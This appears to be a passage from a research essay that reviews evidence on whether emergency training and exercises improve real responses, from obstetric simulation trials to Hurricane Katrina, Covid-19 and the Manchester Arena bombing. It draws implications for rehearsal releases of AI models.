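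These were real emergencies, and the change in technique plausibly explains the fall in injuries. Draycott had been a consultant to the company that makes the training mannequin, so confirmation from elsewhere is desirable. Several other hospitals have reported improvements. In *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011), another before-and-after study, nerve injuries fell by about two-thirds.

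The THISTLE trial was designed to test whether such results would hold more widely. Its published plan, *THISTLE*, argued for a randomised test outside "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres". Twelve large Scottish maternity units agreed to take part. The researchers could not easily deny some units the training permanently, so they used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit gets the training but at a randomly assigned time. Four units started in each of three periods, six months apart. Each unit sent four clinicians on a two-day course, and they then trained their colleagues in their own unit.

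In the trial reported in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues counted babies born at term with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. The score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10 on signs such as breathing and heart rate. Among 87,204 births, 1,291 babies had a low score. The share rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it.

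| Where | Design | Outcome | Before training | After training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol, one hospital | Before and after | Babies injured after shoulder dystocia | 9.3% | 2.3% | Contemporary Pediatrics |
| Bristol, one hospital | Before and after | Low Apgar score at 5 minutes | 0.86% | 0.44% | Papageorgiou and colleagues |
| Hannover, one hospital | Before and after | Nerve injury after shoulder dystocia | 14.6% (7 of 48) | 4.3% (1 of 23) | Papageorgiou and colleagues |
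| Victoria, Australia, 8 units | Before and after | Low Apgar score at 1 minute | 9.1% | 7.7% | Papageorgiou and colleagues |
| Scotland, 12 units | Randomised, stepped wedge | Low Apgar score at 5 minutes | 1.32% | 1.59% | Lenguerrand and colleagues |

The Scottish increase does not mean that training harmed babies, because most births after training in a stepped-wedge trial come late in the study, so anything that raises the number of low scores over the years will look like an effect of training. Lenguerrand and colleagues adjusted for changes over time. When they used the start date each unit had drawn, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training (margin of error from 37% lower to 1% higher). When they used the date each unit actually started, the odds were 1% higher (from 16% lower to 22% higher). They concluded that the training, as the units had implemented it, had no effect.

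The first analysis is compatible with a larger benefit than that conclusion suggests. It also keeps the random assignment, which matters because units that chose to start early may have differed from those that started late. But even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the improvement would be smaller than in Bristol, where the rate of low scores roughly halved.

#### Why Bristol and Scotland differed

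Many of the Scottish units did not deliver the course as its designers intended. Two units never introduced it. Others left out core parts, including the sessions on monitoring the baby's heart, and several left out shoulder dystocia. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that the investigators also thought it unlikely that the units had trained 90% to 95% of their staff within a year, as earlier successful programmes had, but could not check because they did not know how many staff each unit had. The units had little outside support, and a separate national programme on monitoring was running at the same time. *Understanding the Implementation of Effective Intrapartum Training*, a thesis by Collins (2021), examines what helped and hindered the Scottish roll-out.

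This explanation is reasonable, but it should be questioned because supporters of almost any training can blame a poor result on poor delivery. Some of the evidence counts against it. If the units had merely needed more time to train everyone, results should have improved with time, but units that had used the course for two years or more did no better than those that had just begun.

The trial also used a broader measure, the Apgar score. A baby can score low for many reasons, and practice at freeing a trapped shoulder addresses only some of them. Scotland might therefore have had fewer shoulder injuries without much change in Apgar scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bristol also reported a large fall in low Apgar scores.

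Finally, the Bristol figures may overstate the effect of the training. A before-and-after study can't separate that effect from the effects of other changes in the hospital over the same years. Counting injuries per case of shoulder dystocia can also mislead, because trained staff may record milder cases that they would once have ignored, which lowers the injury rate even if just as many babies are hurt. In Hannover, the recorded share of births with shoulder dystocia nearly doubled after training, from 0.27% to 0.50%. In Bristol, it stayed at 2.0% at first but had reached 3.3% by 2009–2012.

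Injuries per birth are a fairer measure. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues' counts, the Bristol hospital had 39 nerve injuries in 15,908 births before the training (about 25 per 10,000), 10 in 13,117 births in the first years after it (about 8 per 10,000), and 8 in 17,073 births in 2009–2012 (about 5 per 10,000). So better record-keeping does not explain the improvement. The same counts imply that injuries per case fell at first from 12.0% to 3.8%, rather than from 9.3% to 2.3%, but the drop is of similar size. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, which followed the hospital over these periods, describes a course that ran every two months. Few of the Scottish units could have matched that frequency in their first year.

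The most likely account combines these explanations. The hospital that invented the course taught it thoroughly, had staff who believed in it and kept it going for more than a decade, and its babies probably benefited. Ordinary hospitals that received a two-day course and a set of materials did less, and their babies benefited less or not at all. The trial is more credible because its authors included Draycott and other researchers from the Bristol studies, who had reason to hope for a better result.

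The difference matters for AI because the best-documented rehearsals are likely to come from the companies that invented them. A good result at such a company would be evidence about its own staff and methods, but weaker evidence for a law or industry code requiring every developer to run such rehearsals, since many would comply with less time, fewer people and little enthusiasm.

#### Other trials of emergency training

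A second randomised trial, TOSTI in the Netherlands, was more encouraging. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, training in a simulation centre halved the odds of injury to newborns from shoulder dystocia, though the margin of error ran from 75% lower to only 1% lower. Women in the trained group also received more large blood transfusions and more drastic treatment for heavy bleeding. The investigators thought the course had encouraged this change in practice, and left severe bleeding out of their combined measure of patient outcomes. They may have been right, but removing an unfavourable result after interpreting it makes the overall benefit less certain. In their model, the benefit began to fade after about three months without refresher sessions, and an AI company may wait years between a rehearsal and the emergency it was for.

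Merriel and colleagues reviewed interactive emergency training in hospitals for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Their 2019 review covered 11 randomised trials with about 2,000 healthcare providers and more than 300,000 patients. As Papageorgiou and colleagues summarise it, training may make little or no difference to survival, and its effects on other outcomes are very uncertain. Evidence Aid's *Interactive training of healthcare providers for managing life‐threatening emergencies in hospital* (2020) also summarises the conclusion as "effects are uncertain". The review found no consistent sign that training worked better when it took place in the staff's own hospital, when several professions trained together or when a larger share of staff took part. This weakens the argument that low coverage explains the Scottish result, although 11 very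 different trials could easily miss such a pattern.

The results look better on measures that are closer to what the training taught. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care* (2019), a systematic review, found significant improvements in staff's knowledge and skills and in how they treated patients, but weaker evidence that stillbirths or maternal deaths fell.

Papageorgiou and colleagues judge PROMPT itself more favourably, counting improvements in 37 of 42 studies. However, their own hospital uses the course, and their count gives a small before-and-after study the same weight as a trial of 87,204 births. Some of these studies can establish little. In the Hannover study, the fall from 14.6% to 4.3% rests on a single injured baby after training, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Papageorgiou and colleagues also list the Scottish trial under worsened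 outcomes, although its authors found no effect in either direction.

### Why rare disasters are so hard to study

Researchers could run the Scottish trial because babies are born every day. Disasters are so rare that a similar trial of disaster exercises would take longer than a career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agencies join a trial and half of them, chosen by lot, hold exercises. If each agency faces a serious emergency once in 50 years, the researchers would see about two a year, one in each group. Suppose the exercises have a large effect, reducing the share of emergencies that go badly from 60% to 40%. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 97 emergencies in each group, and so about 97 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

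Even then, they would have to compare emergencies that have little in common. The number of deaths in an earthquake depends far more on the earthquake itself than on whether hospitals had held exercises. They would also struggle to find agencies that had not exercised. The National Health Service in England, for example, requires its hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years. Authorities are unlikely to suspend such rules for half the country to create a comparison group.

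Researchers have therefore used exercises as a substitute for emergencies. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, drew on more than 70 exercises they had designed and evaluated. They argued that performance in an exercise can stand in for performance in an emergency only if the exercise closely represents what could really happen. They deliberately left open how well performance in an exercise predicts performance in an emergency.

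They also pointed out that evaluators watch individual people make decisions, but usually want to draw conclusions about an organisation or a whole health system. An official may do everything right in an agency with a bad plan, or make up for a bad plan by improvising. Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt note a lack of reliable and validated tools for evaluating exercises. Agencies also seldom use the same measures, so researchers cannot simply combine their results.

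Some of the missing evidence exists but is not public. Savoia and colleagues found that many agencies are reluctant to share data from their exercises because they fear public criticism. They also distinguish exercises meant to show how well prepared an agency is (accountability) from exercises meant to find its faults (improvement). An agency that expects outsiders to read the results has a reason to choose a scenario it can handle. So does an AI company, which could also lose customers if the results were bad.

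Researchers could gather better evidence without waiting for more disasters. In *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, Hunter, Yang and colleagues (2012) proposed running experiments during large exercises. Organisers could randomly assign different scenarios or injects to agencies and compare their responses. California invites all 58 of its local operational areas to its annual statewide exercise, which would provide enough participants at low cost. Such an experiment could show, for example, whether agencies respond faster to one form of warning than to another. It would still only measure performance in an exercise, and agencies that volunteer for research may not be typical. When Hunter and colleagues surveyed participants in the 2010 exercise, only 26% of the hospitals replied.

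Their survey did illustrate that exercises can expose faulty systems, a benefit that can be shown without a control group. Asked about their greatest difficulty in communicating with other organisations, 56% of respondents described equipment or systems that had failed completely or in part. An online system for reporting the status of hospitals had not worked as expected, and staff had to collect data by hand or use radio, fax and messengers. The same system could fail in a real emergency. Exercises are most reliable as tests of this kind, because the faults they reveal exist in the real organisation. It is much harder to establish whether staff are better prepared afterwards.

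A rehearsal release involves both frequent work and very rare decisions. Attempts to get past a classifier may be frequent enough for a trial, as births are, so a company could test different classifier settings on randomly chosen traffic and learn within weeks which one blocks more attacks and fewer legitimate requests. It could also track whether its staff get faster at investigating alarms. But companies will rarely have to withdraw a profitable model, and government agencies will rarely have to act on a company's warning within hours. No trial is likely to measure whether practice improves those decisions, so the evidence has to come from the few occasions when an organisation practised for an emergency and then faced one.

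## Exercises that were followed by the real emergency

The best-known cases are exercises that accurately predicted a disaster but did little to limit the damage, and they are well known partly because things went badly. After a catastrophe, investigators search the files for warnings, and where a government holds exercises every year, they will usually find one. When an exercise exposes a fault and someone repairs it, nobody opens an inquiry. Success stories are biased the other way, because most come from people who ran or took part in the exercises. These cases therefore cannot show how often exercises work, but they do show what happened to particular lessons between the exercise and the emergency.

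### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 people spent eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning what to do if a slow-moving hurricane flooded New Orleans. They came from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and several voluntary organisations. In the scenario, the fictional Hurricane Pam killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation afterwards. Hurricane Katrina hit the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes what happened between the exercise and the real hurricane.

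State planners had asked FEMA for money in August 2000, after a hurricane narrowly missed the city. They received the money in 2004 and had to spend it within months. That left no time to write a plan and then test it, so they used the exercise to write the plan. In FEMA's terms, Pam was as much a workshop as a tabletop exercise. Nobody practised the resulting plan before Katrina.

FEMA also considered the first proposal too expensive, so the state dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins, quoted in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), blamed funding cuts for the omission and for the planners' decision to simulate a less severe storm. Both accounts can be true, since a shortage of money forced the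 planners to drop some topics and the existing studies may explain why they dropped evacuation.

The most serious gap was transport. An earlier study had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. The session on transport did not take place until late July 2005. Participants judged their planning for buses and passengers less than 10% complete, and called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a storm arrived. The city's emergency chief told them the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina hit, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

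During the emergency, FEMA staff copied and shared the draft plans, and the contractor's planners joined the response teams to remind people of what they had agreed. Rescue crews used a method from the workshops, leaving people on the nearest dry ground for others to collect and take to temporary medical stations. The part of the plan that needed crews and boats worked. The crews saved thousands of people and took some of them to two of the three stations that the workshops had planned. But many others waited for days on dry ground without food or water because the buses that the plan also needed did not come.

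It is unclear how far up the government the plan went. According to the Sun Journal (2005), FEMA's director, Michael Brown, was almost sure that the report on Pam had not gone to the White House, and could not show that either secretary of homeland security had received it. But a White House adviser had attended a detailed briefing on the hurricane risk in New Orleans in November 2003 and reported back. So senior officials could have known about the danger without knowing what the plan required of them.

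The evidence that Pam changed the response is fairly good, because the medical stations appear both in the draft plans before the storm and in the rescue operation after it. Nobody can say how many lives this saved. The contractor's president testified that the exercise had saved lives, but had an obvious interest in saying so. Eric Tolbert, a former head of response at FEMA, also thought things would have gone worse without it.

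It is harder to test the committee's view that the response could have been far better if planners had finished earlier. More time would have produced a better transport plan, but someone would still have needed to hire the drivers. The committee found in its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, that Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding itself.

### Alice, Cygnus and Covid-19 in Britain

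In 2016 the British government held one exercise for a coronavirus outbreak and another for a pandemic, but none for a coronavirus pandemic. Exercise Alice, in February, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Officials from the health department, the National Health Service in England and Public Health England discussed an outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. They asked how South Korea had dealt with MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine with those of voluntary self-isolation.

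Exercise Cygnus, in October, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, and the scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The players held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

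*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, used government documents to trace what happened to these findings. The health department was responsible for assigning each of Alice's actions to someone but never did. Its most senior civil servant told the inquiry that staff had partially pursued some of the actions. But nobody wrote the paper on South Korea, although it would have cost almost nothing, and nobody finished the work on quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help, did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

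Cygnus had a formal process for follow-up. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza, though without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion, and asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to continue the work. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but by August 2017 a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources.

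The committee of ministers never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett points out that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer. The board had finished a draft pandemic bill and some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but not the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. In June 2020, during the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

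Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. During that time, the board stopped meeting for a year.

When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had to build one during the pandemic. Public Health England's former chief executive told the inquiry that the agency had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity beforehand and had never planned for mass testing. Yet an exercise in June 2003, after Britain's first case of SARS (also caused by a coronavirus), had already stressed the need for contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes.

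The evidence that officials failed to act is stronger here than in any of the other cases, because the inquiry could compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents. It is less certain how much difference acting would have made. Hallett concludes that the country would have been far better prepared if it had implemented the lessons of past exercises. But the Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so its players did not practise stopping the disease from spreading, and completing all 22 lessons would mainly have given Britain a better plan for influenza. Alice's action on testing was more relevant, but it required only a plan, and the country would still have needed the laboratories.

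Some ministers also argued that the diversion to Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. Preparing for a no-deal Brexit may therefore have helped the government respond to the pandemic, even though it displaced work on pandemic planning.

Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and a plan within six months that states who will do what. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) was still issuing progress updates on this recommendation and had not marked it as closed.

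### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19 in the United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of pandemic exercises in 2019 called Crimson Contagion. The series began with discussions and ended with a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August that involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, more than 100 private organisations and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spread rapidly between people. HHS led the response because the organisers wanted to test an emergency in which FEMA was not in charge.

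HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department had no mechanism for giving tasks to other federal departments and not enough money for the response. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other medical supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and in a pandemic other countries would be competing for the same imports. States did not know which channels to use to get information from the federal government, and they struggled to request supplies. HHS and FEMA used different information systems, which made it hard to maintain a shared picture of events.

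Almost nothing changed before the real pandemic because there was so little time. The official in charge of the exercise signed the report's opening message on 9 December 2019. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the Covid-19 outbreak three weeks later, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Officials at HHS and FEMA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they could not deal with the findings before they had to respond to the pandemic.

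GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes many of the same problems in the real response, including confusion over who was responsible for what, shortages of protective equipment and inconsistent guidance to the states. The exercise's players had assumed that HHS would lead throughout, so it did not prepare them for FEMA taking over in March 2020. HHS had also never practised bringing citizens home from abroad during a pandemic. When the first flight from Wuhan reached the quarantine facility, HHS's agencies were unsure which of them was in charge.

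The people who ran Crimson Contagion had too little time to fix the problems it found, but officials had had years to fix those found in earlier exercises. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. It analysed 19 after-action reports on exercises and real outbreaks from those years, and found that problems with coordination and information recurred throughout. The departments had no joint process for making sure that anyone carried out corrective actions. Officials had also never practised for some problems. None of the 28 exercises whose reports listed the capabilities they tested included supply chain security.

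GAO warns that its sample of reports was not representative, and it did not check what was done about each finding. Its work therefore shows that the problems persisted, but not how many others the departments had solved. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009. They gave the example of HHS and FEMA staff working side by side in the national coordination centre during the pandemic. The two organisations had also worked closely in Crimson Contagion, so the exercise may have helped, but its effect cannot be separated from that of earlier outbreaks using GAO's evidence.

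Crimson Contagion is therefore weak evidence either way about whether exercises improve a response. It was a good forecast, but it came too late for anyone to act on it. Acting on it also might not have been enough, because leaders can respond badly even when the plans are good. The Senate committee's majority, which belonged to the opposing party, blamed the Trump administration for early actions that did not reflect the severity of the crisis.

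### The Manchester Arena bombing

On the night of 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. The area's hospitals, police, ambulance crews and firefighters had all taken part in exercises for attacks like this one, with very different results.

#### The hospitals

The health service had practised twice that March. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 healthcare staff, mainly commanders, talked through a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. The scenario involved two incidents and about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff used the plan in real time to respond to a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. The exercise represented 187 casualties on whiteboards, using the Emergo Train System. The ambulance service decided where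 to send each patient, and the hospitals practised sorting and treating those sent to them. The organisers wanted to improve the plan as well as teach it.

Less than two months later, staff needed the plan. In interviews with Skryabina and colleagues, they said that having practised it so recently made the response easier to coordinate. They felt confident in their roles and adjusted the response as the night went on.

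These accounts are plausible because they concern a specific plan that staff had used only weeks earlier, but they are self-reported. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, but this does not show that they performed better. Several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had taken part in the response. The study provides moderate evidence that staff used what they had practised, but little evidence that more patients survived as a result.

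#### The police and fire services

Greater Manchester Police had practised for a similar attack a year before the Manchester Arena bombing. In May 2016 Exercise Winchester Accord simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. The exercise overwhelmed the force duty officer, the police inspector who takes initial charge of a major incident. According to The Independent, an official inspector warned an assistant chief constable that year that the duty officer could become overburdened in a terrorist attack. In July 2016 Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room, the foyer where the bomb went off ten months later.

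Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had failed to act on lessons from earlier exercises, and that doing so could have reduced the burden on the duty officer. On the night of the bombing, the officer again had too much to do. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity".

The Independent reported the inquiry's counsel as saying that all the issues from these exercises arose in some form on the night. ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* summarises the findings similarly, saying that many of the night's failures had already occurred in exercises or real emergencies. Under a joint programme, the emergency services' commanders were supposed to meet in one place or, failing that, keep in close contact. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, reports that they did neither, and that the system had failed in the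 same way before.

Firefighters took two hours to arrive after the Manchester Arena bombing, and only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* calls the fire service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". The inquiry concluded that, overall, the emergency services had performed "far below the standard" expected of them, as quoted by Jacques (2022) in *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*.

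#### Why the accounts differ

Who did the judging may partly explain why the hospitals seem to have learned from their exercises and the police seem not to have. In the study, healthcare staff assessed their own performance in a survey and interviews, whereas a public inquiry examined the emergency services after 22 people had died. A similar survey of police officers might have produced more positive results.

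The lessons also differed in kind. Healthcare staff practised a plan and then used it, so they benefited even if nobody did anything more between March and May. Winchester Accord exposed a fault in how the police organised their command. Practising did not repair that fault, because somebody had to reassign part of the duty officer's work.

Socrates prepared ambulance crews for only part of their work. They had used the new plan to decide which hospital should receive each patient, but this helps little until someone has reached the patients. The exercise also covered care at the scene, but moving symbols on a whiteboard is poor practice for entering a room where there may be another attacker.

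### The Mekong countries and South Korea

The two most encouraging examples from public health have the weakest evidence. Between August and October 2006, Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam each held a tabletop exercise on pandemic influenza. In March 2007, 59 people from these Mekong countries met for a two-day joint exercise. They included officials responsible for immigration, farming, tourism and defence as well as health. The countries already belonged to a regional network for monitoring disease.

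*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes these exercises and similar ones in the Middle East and East Africa. In China, Laos and Myanmar, between 88% and 94% of participants rated the overall quality as good or excellent. Fewer agreed that the exercises had found important gaps (50% in China, 73% in Myanmar and 77% in Laos). Dausey and Moore suggest several reasons, including that officials in some countries may have been uncomfortable pointing out their government's weaknesses.

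There is little record of what the Mekong countries changed before the 2009 influenza pandemic. In 2013 interviews, health leaders from some countries in the wider programme said they had reused the exercise materials, and one country with no previous experience had gone on to hold many exercises of its own. The main obstacles to continuing were a lack of money and limited support from leaders.

Only one sentence of the article claims that the exercises helped in 2009. It says that countries that had exercised together reported that this had improved their response. Dausey and Moore designed and ran the programme, and the countries were judging exercises they had taken part in. Officials may well have found it easier to call one another in 2009 because they had met in 2007. But they also knew one another through the disease network, which could have had the same effect without any exercise.

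South Korean health officials held a tabletop exercise about an unknown pneumonia in December 2019, shortly before Covid-19 reached the country. South Korea then expanded testing unusually fast. Hallett attributes the rapid response to what the country had developed after its MERS outbreak of 2015, including a network of public and private laboratories that could scale up testing, spare beds for isolating patients and rooms equipped with ventilators. No country can build laboratories in a few weeks, so the exercise could at most have helped officials decide sooner how to use what they already had. A few days matter early in an epidemic, but any such gain is hard to measure.

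Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also expanded testing quickly. South Korea and Taiwan therefore owed much of their advantage to real outbreaks rather than to exercises. British officials had much of the same information, because they had discussed the South Korean outbreak during Alice and asked for a paper on it. But Britain had had only one confirmed case of SARS, and perhaps a government is more willing to fund laboratories when it has recently had to quarantine thousands of people. The countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. If it is right, a harmless rehearsal may teach people what to do without giving anyone enough reason to fund it.

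### What carried over and what did not

The table compares what was ready in each case when the emergency came. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the exercise improved the response, which is separate from whether officials acted on its findings.

| Exercise | Time before the emergency | Ready or in use | Not ready | Evidence of a better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | Rescue method, medical stations | Buses and drivers | Moderate |
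| Alice and Cygnus | 3 to 4 years | Draft bill, some planning for excess deaths | Mass testing, quarantine, extra care capacity | Weak |
| Crimson Contagion | About 5 months | Possibly closer work between HHS and FEMA | Money, legal powers, medical supplies | Weak |
| Elsa and Socrates | 2 months | Plan for distributing casualties | Unclear | Moderate |
| Winchester Accord and Sherman | 10 to 12 months | Little | Support for the duty officer, joint command | None |
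| Mekong exercises | About 2 years | Possibly contacts between countries | Unclear | Very weak |
| South Korea's tabletop | Weeks | Possibly faster decisions on testing | Unclear | Weak |

Skills, plans and probably contacts carried over better than findings that called for money or political decisions. Rescue crews in New Orleans used a method they had helped develop, and hospital staff in Manchester used a plan they had practised, but nobody supplied the buses, laboratories or $10 billion that the findings called for.

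Cost and politics do not fully explain these cases. The British health department could have produced the paper on South Korea in a few weeks, and Greater Manchester Police could presumably have given its duty officer more help without asking a minister, but neither did. Yet British officials did draft a pandemic bill, which is a political document. Whether the benefit was complete when the exercise ended fits these cases better. People could use what they had learned even if their organisation did nothing more. Other lessons required further work, which in most of these cases nobody finished in time.

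Recent practice may also have mattered. The healthcare staff in Manchester had exercised within the previous two months and said that this helped, while more than three years passed after Cygnus, which gave the British government time to forget its lessons. The seven cases in the table are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of the kind of lesson. Long gaps also allow time for repairs. Crimson Contagion was still fresh in people's memory, but it had not led to any extra factories.

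This suggests that rehearsal releases of AI models are likely to benefit the company's own staff most. Engineers who have tuned a classifier keep the classifier and the experience, and an investigator who has called a government agency once knows whom to call. A rehearsal may also show that the agency needs staff on call at night, or that it lacks the legal power to act on a warning. Those findings are closer to the 12 actions from Alice, and a company that only publishes them cannot ensure that anyone acts on them. A company that has practised warning one agency may also find in a real emergency that the government has put another in charge, as American states found in March 2020.

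## Which features made exercises useful and which made them empty

Some exercises change nothing because their organisers left no way for them to go wrong. Others expose real faults that nobody then repairs, as happened with most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. Researchers know more about unrepaired faults, because organisations write after-action reports that others can read and compare. Advice on designing a good exercise comes mainly from people who run them, and rests more on their experience than on comparisons between exercises.

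### What after-action reports leave out

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) analysed 91 reports that American health departments, hospitals and other bodies had submitted to a national database. All the reports were about real emergencies, 55 about the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 and 36 about hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. The aim was to find problems that planners should build into future exercises, and much the same problems appeared in both kinds of emergency. Of 179 statements about running an emergency operations centre, the office that coordinates a response, 23% described confusion over roles and 17% described staff who did not know or did not use the Incident Command System, the standard American scheme for who commands whom. Neither complaint was significantly more common in the pandemic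 than in the hurricanes.

Many of the reports gave readers little to act on. One agency recommended that it "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but could not describe what the plan would contain. Many reports also lacked examples of what had gone wrong and analysis of why. An airport's 2013 improvement plan, published by the National Academies, is much more useful. It calls for training so that aircraft fire crews take command as soon as they reach the scene, names the battalion chief responsible, and gives a start date of 1 May and a completion date of 31 July.

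Savoia and colleagues thought agencies wrote vague reports partly because they were short of staff and expertise, and partly because they feared state and federal officials would use the reports to hold them to account. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, a review of the evidence, also lists legal liability among the barriers. It found that people are most likely to learn from after action reviews that draw on a broad range of perspectives, allow time for reflection and look for root causes.

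The 91 reports do not prove that any one agency failed to learn, because the researchers pooled them and did not follow individual agencies from one emergency to the next. Different health departments may each have met the same problem once. The counts also depend on what people chose to write down. More than 90% of the hurricane reports contained nothing about warning the public, but some warnings may still have gone badly.

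Few organisations publish a second report, so following one over time is difficult. For *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, Brennan and Abimbola (2024) searched a public WHO website for reviews with a comparable follow-up and found three pairs, from Nigeria, Botswana and South Sudan.

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, tried to explain why organisations repeatedly fail to learn the same lessons. They read reports on major incidents and spent a day with 11 senior American incident managers, whose experience included the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Katrina. To learn a lesson, an organisation has to find the cause of a problem, design a new procedure, practise it and make it routine. Of these steps, the managers thought organisations most often neglected practice. Writing the report made people feel that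 they had learned, but under stress they went back to their old habits. A chief from Oklahoma City expected to be ready for the next big incident after the bombing, but met the same problems again.

The managers also recalled that every police tactical team in the country changed its procedure for active gunmen within 18 months of the shooting at Columbine High School. They credited frightened parents, a local police department that admitted its mistake, and a network that sent the new procedure to every force. By contrast, firefighters waited five years for rapid intervention teams, although many knew the teams were necessary. These are the recollections of 11 people, but they fit the suggestion from South Korea and Taiwan that a real scare prompts governments to act in a way that a rehearsal may not.

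### What the designers of exercises recommend

Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, evaluated 38 exercises run by Harvard's public health school. They concluded that the exercises clarified people's roles, spread knowledge between organisations and exposed faults such as unclear leadership, weak communication with the public and too little laboratory capacity. They recommended making exercises realistic, involving several professions and evaluating the exercises with reliable measures.

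The researchers were judging their own programme, but the faults seem to have been genuine, since Savoia and Biddinger later also found confusion over roles and command in reports from real emergencies.

The review by Chambers and colleagues recommends ten practices. It used only qualitative findings, because none of the quantitative results in its 15 studies were relevant to the question. None of the recommendations is therefore based on comparing exercises that followed a practice with exercises that did not. The ratings in the table are relative, and even the practices rated "strongest" are supported only by well-informed judgement.

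| Recommended practice | Support in the review | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one main aim early | Lessons from 31 tabletop exercises and other organisers' experience, though most of the exercises reviewed had several aims | Middling |
| Base the content on known problems or required skills | Lessons from the same 31 exercises, and a few smaller evaluations | Middling |
| Teach participants before or during the exercise | Surveys of participants in several exercises | Middling |
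| Make the scenario realistic | Several organisers agree, but a tailored scenario is harder for others to reuse | Weak |
| Bring different agencies and roles together | Many studies agree, but they differ on whether to group people by role | Middling |
| Check that the people whom the decisions require are there | Organisers saw players make wrong assumptions about absent agencies | Middling |
| Choose skilled facilitators and train them | Reflections by organisers | Weak |
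| Ask specific questions with a time limit | A few evaluations by organisers | Weak |
| Match the evaluation to the aim | A review of 64 studies, and a framework based on more than 70 exercises | Strongest |
| Follow up with debriefings and improvement plans | Many studies describe doing this, but mostly after a single exercise | Weak |

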